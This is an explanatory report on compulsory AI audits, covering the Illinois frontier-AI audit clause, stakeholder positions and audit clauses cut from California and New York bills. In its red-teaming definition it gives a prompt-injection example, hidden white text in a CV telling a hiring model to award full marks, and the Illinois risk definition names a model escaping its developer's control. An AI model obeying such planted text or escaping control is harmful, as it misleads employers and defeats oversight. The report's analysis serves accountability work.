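# Compulsory Audits and Evaluations in AI Regulation: What They Require and Why They Are Disputed

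## What an AI audit is and what a law requiring one must settle

An AI audit is a structured, evidence-based check of whether a company or an AI system meets a stated criterion. Companies that build AI test their own products, and some invite outsiders to test them too. In the 2020s legislators began to make outside checks compulsory, including in New York City for hiring software and in the European Union for the largest online platforms. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Such requirements meet strong resistance, and legislatures have cut many of them from bills before passage. The dispute is partly about substance and partly a result of people using the word "audit" for activities that have little in common.

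### Evaluation, red-teaming, impact assessment, conformity assessment and audit

*Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use these terms interchangeably and warned that the terms risk losing their meaning. An imaginary hiring tool helps to distinguish them. A developer trains a general-purpose language model. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that scores job applications. An employer, called the "deployer" in AI law, uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

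An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do or how it behaves. A tester might submit several thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and measure the gap in scores. The result is a number, but the test does not determine whether that number is acceptable. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the tool fail, perhaps by hiding a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to award full marks. Bogen points out that the term covers two jobs. Looking for unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers with few restrictions, while checking a particular safeguard may require specialists and a fixed protocol.

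An impact assessment is a written forecast in which the employer's staff set down, before they start using the tool, whom it could harm, how badly, and what they will do about it. Conformity assessment, which comes from product law, means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. In the EU, the firm that sells the hiring tool has to show that it meets the legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those on data quality, logging and human oversight. The seller carries out this procedure itself for some products, and an approved outside body does so for others.

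An audit starts from a criterion. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. For the hiring tool, the criterion could be a number, for example that the tool must select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. It could also be a procedure, such as a requirement that the software firm repeat the paired-name test before every release, as its own policy promises. An auditor working to the procedural criterion may never examine the tool itself. She reads test logs, checks dates, talks to engineers and reports whether the firm kept its promise, but it is not her job to judge whether the paired-name test is any good.

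Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the same distinction more generally, between generating facts and analysing evidence. The non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test new models for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report on sabotage risk by the developer Anthropic. Buck thinks the two probably require very different skills, and finds it odd that widely cited papers run them together. One of the papers he has in mind, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), includes both, with auditors verifying a developer's claims and also evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. It is reasonable to want both, but if a bill says only "audit", auditors may just read documents when the bill's sponsors wanted them to test models.

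Audits also differ in how much confidence their conclusions deserve. ISO notes that auditors generally work from samples because their time and resources are limited. The resulting degree of confidence is called the assurance level, and Brundage and colleagues propose four for AI. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out deception on anything material. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now. The levels differ largely in how much access the auditor has. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

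### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by who does them, and ISO's scheme has three types. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the company checks itself or someone checks on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the company checks it. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation, such as a certification body or a government agency, checks it.

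The scheme fits AI law imperfectly. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses the term "contracted second party", so a firm that a developer hires might be a second party in NTIA's terms and a third party in ISO's. If the same firm advised only the developer's management, ISO would class its work as internal. In the debate over AI bills, "third party" usually means a body other than the developer or its customer, even if the developer pays it. NTIA uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, which is stricter than ISO's usage.

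### Two families of law

Laws that require checks on AI fall into two families. The first deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and includes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same trend. These laws centre on the safety framework, a document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), found the thresholds in the three states materially identical. Dunne (2026), in a commentary for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, describes the Illinois Act as the third piece of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. Of the three,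 only the Illinois Act requires an audit.

The other family covers systems that help make decisions about particular people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a course of treatment. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* cites Colorado's AI Act, as signed in May 2024, as the contrasting American example. The EU's and Vietnam's rules for high-risk systems also belong to this family. According to the law firm Cooley, Vietnam's rules require conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment. These laws apply to a system because of its use rather than its size, so even a tiny model may be covered if it screens tenants.

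Auditors face different problems in the two families. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, which an auditor can count by sex or race. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate a failure rate, so an auditor of catastrophic risk examines precautions instead. The Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

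The imaginary hiring tool could fall under both families, with one auditor examining the developer of the underlying model and another examining the scores that applicants receive. The Illinois statute is the only frontier-model law in the country with a third-party audit requirement, but New York City already required bias audits of hiring tools. The law firm DLA Piper therefore makes a common overstatement in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) when it calls the statute the only AI law in the country with such a requirement.

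### The Illinois clause, line by line

The audit clause, Section 10(d) of the Act, applies to a "large frontier developer". Such a company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must retain an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance to examine. The clause sets no deadline for completing the audit.

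Any third party may conduct the audit if it has "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. No state body licenses or approves the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing that the Act does not define.

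Published readings differ on what the auditor examines. Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper describes one that covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work* (2026), writes that the audits confirm companies' compliance with their own standards.

The statute's text shows that the audit covers compliance with Section 10. The clause calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the passages on the auditor's report repeat "this Section". The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole statute, as they did a few lines later in giving the auditor unredacted versions of published materials. Section 10 is titled "Frontier AI framework", but it also requires transparency reports on new models and regular summaries to the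 state of risks from internal use, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents to the state, file a disclosure statement with a fee, and protect whistleblowers fall outside it. Latham & Watkins and Cooley therefore read the clause too broadly. DLA Piper identifies the right section, though its description could lead a client to forget the transparency reports. The NYU reading captures the core of the audit, because Section 10 makes a developer's promises in its own framework legally binding.

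Section 17, however, lets a developer satisfy the Act by following an equivalent federal regime only if that regime includes third-party audits of risk assessment and incident reporting that are at least equivalent to those the Act requires. Its drafters seem to have assumed that Illinois auditors would review incident reporting, but this implication is too indirect to override the plain words of the audit clause. A cautious developer might still ask its auditor to cover incident reporting as well.

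The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the security of unreleased model weights. The Act sets no minimum for any of them. An auditor can report that a developer set a threshold, ran the tests and followed its own rule about the results, but the Act gives the auditor no standard for judging whether the threshold was too high. The Act also does not clearly require anyone outside the company to test a model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risk, and Latham & Watkins calls the same language in the California and New York laws a self-described policy commitment. Illinois therefore requires an outside audit but leaves outside evaluation largely to the developer.

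The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. For security, the developer may require the auditor to review them on its own premises, limit note-taking and copying, and set confidentiality terms. The access clause does not mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do either would have to argue that it falls under "materials".

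The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them;
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
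- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The clause names no assurance level, so two auditors could sign reports that look alike after very different amounts of digging.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. However, another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters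 foresaw that officials might hold one but gave them no way to obtain it.

The emergency management agency can impose penalties itself, but only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees. For a breach of the audit clause, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by civil action. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer is liable if it skips the audit, fails to publish or transmit a required document, or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable report has no automatic effect, so the developer can keep selling the model and faces no deadline to fix it. The report may still harm the developer because, as Cooley warns, it can show regulators where to look. A favourable report does not give the developer immunity, because the Act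 leaves duties under other laws intact. The penalty section sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### The choices a drafter faces

Each part of the clause settles a question that anyone drafting an audit requirement faces, and other laws and proposals settle these questions differently. The draft Great American AI Act in Congress, for instance, would have the federal government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that developers would hire as auditors. Some proposals add a liability shield, which reduces a company's legal exposure if it passed an audit or followed a standard.

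| Choice | Illinois | Other possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Training compute and revenue | Use in decisions about people; closeness to the best current capabilities, as Brundage and colleagues define the frontier |
| Standard | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Detailed requirements from a legislature or standards body |
| Auditor | Any competent private third party | A licensed IVO; a public agency |
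| Payment | By the developer, whatever the result | By a regulator or from a common fund |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Model internals, records of computing use and staff interviews |
| Consequences | Redacted publication; fines for skipping the audit | No sale without a pass; a liability shield after one |

A drafter must make these choices together because each affects the others. A competent auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures by reading documents, which is roughly what Illinois provides for, and modest fines suit a finding of that kind. If a failed audit could keep a model off the market, the developer would contest every finding, and "best practices" would be too vague a standard to defend in court. The auditor would need to test the model as well as read documents, and it would be much harder to justify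 letting the company pay its own auditor.

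## What companies, campaign groups, researchers and voters say about compulsory audits

Most organisations that comment on AI policy in the United States want someone to check AI systems for harm, but they disagree about whether the law should require those checks and whether outsiders should do them. In 2023 several large trade associations opposed compulsory outside audits, and OpenAI was undecided. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for such audits, while trade associations such as TechNet had changed their positions much less.

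### The 2023 consultation

In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA counted more than 1,440 comments on the 34 questions it asked the public in April 2023 about holding AI developers and deployers to account. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from people writing for an organisation or in an institutional role. Of the latter group, 48 per cent came from industry (roughly 84 comments), 37 per cent from nonprofit advocacy groups (roughly 65) and 15 per cent from universities and other research bodies (roughly 26).

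These commenters wrote because they had a stake or a strong view, not because anyone sampled them. A trade association with hundreds of members counts as one commenter, the same as a small charity. NTIA also gave no tally for and against compulsory audits. Its *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) lists areas of agreement as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", without figures. The consultation is therefore good evidence of who held which position and why, but not of how common each position was.

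Commenters came closest to agreement on internal assessment. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), many thought that companies should assess their own systems. IBM wanted every organisation that deploys AI to initially assess the system's potential for harm, and to keep detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses. Microsoft recommended impact assessments and red-teaming. Several trade associations, including TechNet and the software industry's BSA, added that internal assessment was ready for use while the standards for outside assessment were immature. NTIA accepted that internal methods were more developed but concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. The engineers' association IEEE called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

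BSA also warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. This is plausible, since staff write more guardedly when they expect a hostile reader. But the objection applies only to publication, because an outside auditor could read a candid internal assessment in confidence.

Commenters disagreed much more about making audits compulsory. The table lists some of the positions that NTIA cites in *Required Evaluations* (2024), roughly from least to most compulsion.

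| Commenter | What it wanted in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Business Roundtable (chief executives of large US companies) | Self-assessment by industry, with no uniform requirement for outside assessment |
| TechNet (technology trade association) | No compulsory third-party audits yet, because they would be premature |
| HRPA (association of human-resources executives) | No compulsory third-party audits of employment tools for now |
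| BSA (software trade association) | Compulsory impact assessments by both developers and deployers |
| Anthropic | Compulsory red-teaming of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build |
| ARC (research group that tested models for dangerous capabilities) | Perhaps compulsory measurement of dangerous capabilities before training or release |
| GovAI (AI governance research centre) | Compulsory third-party audits of foundation models and their developers' governance, before and after release |

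The American labour federation AFL-CIO also considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. Not all nonprofit commenters favoured audits, however. ALEC, a nonprofit association of conservative state legislators and businesses, urged the government in *A Free-Market Roadmap to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to consider voluntary codes of conduct and industry-driven standards. Its view was close to that of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which wanted a voluntary, risk-based process.

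Opponents of compulsory audits objected mainly to their cost and to the lack of standards. The Chamber put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both can be right, because they probably had different companies in mind. A $500,000 audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue, but it could bankrupt a small seller of hiring software.

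The argument about standards is harder to answer. HRPA wrote that mature and accepted standards for judging bias in AI systems did not yet exist, which few people could have disputed in 2023. HRPA and TechNet took this as a reason to wait. Another commenter, Farley, argued that the market, if it had any effect, would probably reward lax audits, so the government would have to secure the independence and quality of auditors. If Farley was right, waiting would not by itself produce good standards. NTIA favored requiring independent evaluations "where warranted", which left open most of the choices a drafter has to make.

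### The 2025 consultation

In early 2025, the White House held a much larger consultation on what its AI Action Plan should contain. It followed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so it invited comments about growth and competition more than about audits. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed all 10,068 published responses.

The researchers read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model to sort the full set by type of institution and by outlook. The model could give each submission two of six outlook labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". In an initial comparison, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of institution about 99 per cent of the time and on outlook about 85 per cent. This agreement shows that the sorting is fairly repeatable, though both models could make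 the same mistakes. The researchers also corrected a few errors by hand.

The totals give little information about views on audits. After the model had discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, 9,318 of the remaining 9,583 fell under "Civil Society". That category included individuals, campaigners, universities, trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector, so it grouped the US Chamber of Commerce with the civil-rights groups that oppose it on regulation. None of the six outlooks corresponds to a view on audits either. For example, Carvão and colleagues discuss IBM as a "Responsible AI Advocate", but IBM recommended voluntary impact assessments instead of compulsory third-party audits.

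The close readings are more useful because they show that some AI investors did not share the 2023 agreement on internal assessment. The venture-capital firm True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups", and Andreessen Horowitz, a larger investor, opposed "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". In contrast, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil-rights groups, asked for legally enforceable bias audits as well as impact assessments.

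### Experts and voters

Specialists in AI safety and governance were much more supportive of outside audits than most of the industry. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do to 92 experts from the laboratories, academia and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. But the researchers chose whom to ask, and experts could agree that laboratories should commission audits without wanting the law to require them. The survey is best read as a record of what these experts thought in spring 2023, when hardly anyone had tried such an audit.

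Pollsters usually ask the general public about AI regulation more broadly than audits. In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup asked US adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty per cent chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, while 9 per cent chose developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. The result suggests that voters would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but it does not show which kind of check they would trust. The question did not mention auditors or costs, and someone who chose rules might want a government inspector, a ban on some uses or an annual audit by an accounting firm.

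Members of the public who write to the government also rarely say who should audit whom. Carvão and colleagues single out 463 comments that the model could not give a valid second label, which contained few detailed proposals. Many of the writers saw the use of copyrighted work to train AI as theft and called for stricter regulation or even a halt to development. The writers' distrust of AI companies is a reason to want outside checks, but an audit of a safety framework would not address most of their complaints.

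### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported developing registration and licensing requirements for the most capable future models. A licence could require a developer to assess risks before deployment. The company also saw a role for voluntary commitments, even before new laws took full effect. This position was less hostile to regulation than later summaries suggest. NTIA, for example, cites OpenAI for the view that voluntary commitments "should suffice", at least on matters such as pre-deployment testing. OpenAI took no firm position on outside audits. It thought that third-party assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and listed open questions, including how to select auditors and what they should measure a company against.

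By 2025 the company had shifted its emphasis towards protection from state law. It urged the White House to have federal law override state rules so that a "patchwork of regulations" would not slow innovation. Carvão and colleagues placed it among the accelerationists.

OpenAI voiced support for compulsory audits in 2026. In June it set out a plan for federal law in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists independent assessment and auditing among the plan's elements. On July 15, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, named independent audits, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the three core elements that states should adopt, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. On September 9, his *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026)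 called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, two of which dealt with the people who would assess or audit AI. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

Six days later Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, called this the first time that OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. It may have been the first such bill that OpenAI supported, but the July post had already said that federal law should require independent audits.

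OpenAI's support also depends on the kind of check. It accepts states requiring someone to check whether a developer kept its promises, but wants models tested under national rules. In July Lehane praised Illinois for requiring independent verification of key disclosures, but argued that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", which federal experts could do better. In September he again said he preferred federal technical assessments, but accepted that California could help set the rules until Congress acted. OpenAI would confine these duties to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

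Journalists have suggested less flattering motives. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that OpenAI's president helps to fund a political group that wants federal law to override the states. This is a fair reason to discount the company's statements somewhat. However, OpenAI already wanted a single national regime in 2025, so that wish alone cannot explain why it now wants the regime to include audits. The company may support audits to get Congress to agree to such a regime, or it may have become more worried about its own models, and its public statements are consistent with both explanations.

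OpenAI's voluntary arrangements give some idea of what it would like a law to contain. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas of work and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the developer to fix problems before the assessors publish them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

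The objection about standards has also been raised against OpenAI's new position. In a commentary on the June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, argued that third-party audits and several of the plan's other requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. TechNet and HRPA used much the same argument in 2023 to oppose any mandate, whereas the institute was asking what policymakers would need in place to make one work.

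### How Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic has changed its mind mostly about timing. It recommended compulsory red-teaming in 2023. In March 2024 it wrote that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and it proposed trying out a testing regime first to learn what worked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, quotes the 2024 passage beside one from June 2026, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory testing by a qualified third party and for a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. He draws a comparison with aircraft and the Federal Aviation Administration.

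Anthropic's submission to the 2025 consultation falls between the two. The company wrote that developers should have to test for critical national-security risks "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose them. By June 2026 Amodei thought this condition had been met, as he considered the risks "clearly here". He did not claim that the experiments proposed in 2024 had settled which tests to use, and in its framework that month the company still asked the government to develop standards for evaluators and help pay for their work.

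Amodei's proposal goes much further than the clause that Illinois passed, and further than a general endorsement of independent audits, because a bad result could keep a model off the market. Both companies support audits, but they may disagree about what should happen when a model fails one. The two companies are also unusual in the industry. Carvão and colleagues found in 2025 that the large technology companies' submissions contained little advocacy for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

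### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade associations

Google, Meta and Microsoft all commented on the 2025 Action Plan, and Carvão and colleagues do not report that any of them asked for compulsory third-party audits. Google supported model cards and technical reports, in which a developer describes its own model, as long as they did not force it to disclose trade secrets. It also wanted rules proportionate to how AI is used, and federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Meta objected to the complexity of state regulation and devoted much of its submission to the benefits of openly released models. Microsoft favoured regulation by sector and risk, built on existing law and the voluntary risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

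The submissions show only that the three companies preferred disclosure and self-assessment and had not publicly joined the call for compulsory outside checks. They do not amount to a rejection of every possible audit law. They answered a broad question about national strategy in March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic made their proposals. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed supporters and opponents of SB 813, the California bill on standards for auditors. None of the three companies was on the list, but neither were OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company's absence is little evidence of its view.

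Four trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) wrote a letter opposing AB 1405, a companion bill on the registration of AI auditors. They argued that independence and professional standards mattered perhaps even more than whether an auditor was a third party. They wanted auditors to hold credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for misconduct, and they described the supply of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". The committee's staff inferred that the main obstacle to audit requirements was the lack of such a framework and "not a lack of interest in AI auditing".

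That inference is generous. SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards for AI auditors and procedures for suspending those who broke them, which is much of what the letter had asked for. Yet TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Chamber opposed it unless it was amended. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to cover health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that the legal status of the standards was unclear. TechNet feared that California's idea of best practice would conflict with those of other states, and cited proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. These objections would be weaker against a national scheme that drew on established standards bodies. If the associations also opposed such a scheme, it would be reasonable to conclude that they object to compulsory audits as such.

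### The division among campaign groups

Campaign groups mostly agree that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems. They disagree about whether an audit requirement would strengthen the law or replace firmer rules.

The civil-rights and labour groups that ask for audits see them as a way to get evidence that companies would otherwise withhold. Some newer safety organisations also want states to build up the auditing profession. The Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, supported SB 813 because there was no reliable standard for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Encode, another advocacy group, was worried about who would control the standards, so it offered its support on condition that the legislature, and not only the governor, appoint members of the bill's commission. The bill's author agreed to give legislative leaders two of the appointments.

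Three other groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, expressed a more basic distrust of any regime that relies on voluntary compliance or "outsources key aspects of the process to industry", in a joint report that NTIA quotes. NTIA cites this in support of compulsory independent evaluation, and it is an argument against letting companies assess themselves. But it could equally apply to a law under which the developer writes its own safety framework and chooses and pays its auditor. On this view, such an audit could do harm, because it would give official standing to the company's own rules and make it easier for legislators to avoid writing theirs.

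Some groups think the value of compulsory audits depends on the rest of the law. In *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), CAIDP wanted compulsory audits, impact assessments and certification throughout a system's life, but warned that these would have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. Researchers at Princeton CITP (2023), a university centre for technology policy, recommended several overlapping mechanisms so that accountability would not depend on any single one.

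The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times, in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), reported a revolt against the draft and named labour unions and consumer advocates. A union that had asked for compulsory checks in 2023 could consistently oppose this bill because, in exchange for the audits, it would have lost for three years the state laws that it might have wanted companies to obey.

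## What happened to audit clauses in legislation, 2024 to 2026

Before Illinois passed its Act in 2026, legislators in California and New York had put a requirement to hire an outside AI auditor in at least seven bills. None had become law with the requirement intact. In most cases, legislators removed the clause and proceeded with the rest of the bill.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took about 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to assess their compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, lists the much heavier duties that SB 1047 would have imposed alongside the audits. A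 developer would have needed the ability to shut its system down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He did not object to audits. In the industry campaign against the bill, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress mostly attacked the liability provisions, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The audit clause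 failed with the rest of the bill, so the veto is little evidence of how strongly anyone opposed that clause.

Newsom then commissioned a report from academics and policy experts, who in June 2025 recommended independent risk assessment alongside transparency. SB 53, Wiener's narrower second attempt, had no audit duty when it reached the Assembly privacy committee in July, and the committee added one. The amendment, described in the committee's earlier *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to undergo an annual third-party audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The duty would have started only in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

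The audit clause lasted about six weeks and was gone by early September. The committee attributed its removal and the bill's other changes to "opposition concerns". Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. That last change made the loss of the audits worse because, as Transformer pointed out, enforcement now depended on whistleblowers and incident reports. An outside tester who saw a developer break its own rules would have no protection under the bill for reporting it.

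Removing the audits did not end the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet thanked Wiener for the changes but still refused to support the bill unless he amended it further. They objected to the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the deadline for reporting incidents, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. Anthropic supported the bill without asking for the audits to be restored. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025.

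### Chatbots, health care and automated decisions

Audit clauses in bills about particular uses of AI did no better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced them in its 2026 analysis of SB 813.

| Bill | Who would have needed an audit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Legislators removed the clause; Newsom signed the bill |
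| AB 1064 | Developers of companion chatbots for children | Legislators removed the clause; Newsom vetoed the bill anyway |
| SB 503 | Developers of AI for health care | Legislators removed the clause; the bill was waiting for an Assembly vote in July 2026 |
| AB 1018 | Developers of systems that make or assist consequential decisions about people | The clause was still there in July 2026, but the bill was waiting for a Senate vote |

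These companies had little in common with frontier developers. Chatbot operators face questions about how their products respond to suicidal teenagers, and health-care developers face questions about biased treatment. A tester can send a chatbot several hundred messages about self-harm and read the answers. This makes it much harder to argue that nobody knows how to do the audit, as opponents of SB 1047 could argue about catastrophic risk. These bills lost their audit clauses too, which suggests that the difficulty of measuring catastrophic risk was not the only problem.

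The committee's explanation, that there was no framework for auditors, is plausible, but the committee had a stake in it. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1018, AB 1064 and AB 1405, and the explanation supported the case for AB 1405, which would register AI auditors.

### New York removed its clause before passage

New York legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing the bill in June 2025. As introduced on March 27, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an annual independent audit and gave the Attorney General the right to see the unredacted report. The New York State Senate's first amended text kept the audit, but its second, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not. The legislation tracker BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates those two texts to June 3 and June 10, and passage to June 12.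 The bill therefore had no audit clause when Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it in December. This sequence contradicts the account of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which writes that the state "initially passed" an audit requirement that disappeared after months of negotiations.

The policy firm MultiState reported in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) that the audit clause had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness, but did not say who raised them. The same amendment also removed the bill's whistleblower protections. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, said that existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in question. The audits had no comparable substitute. The final text still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but it no longer required a third-party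 audit.

The fines also changed before passage, in a way that favoured the developers that spent the most on training. The original bill capped the fine for a first violation at 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and at 15 per cent for later violations. The June 3 text replaced these with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums stayed the same for a developer that had spent $200 million, but for one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million.

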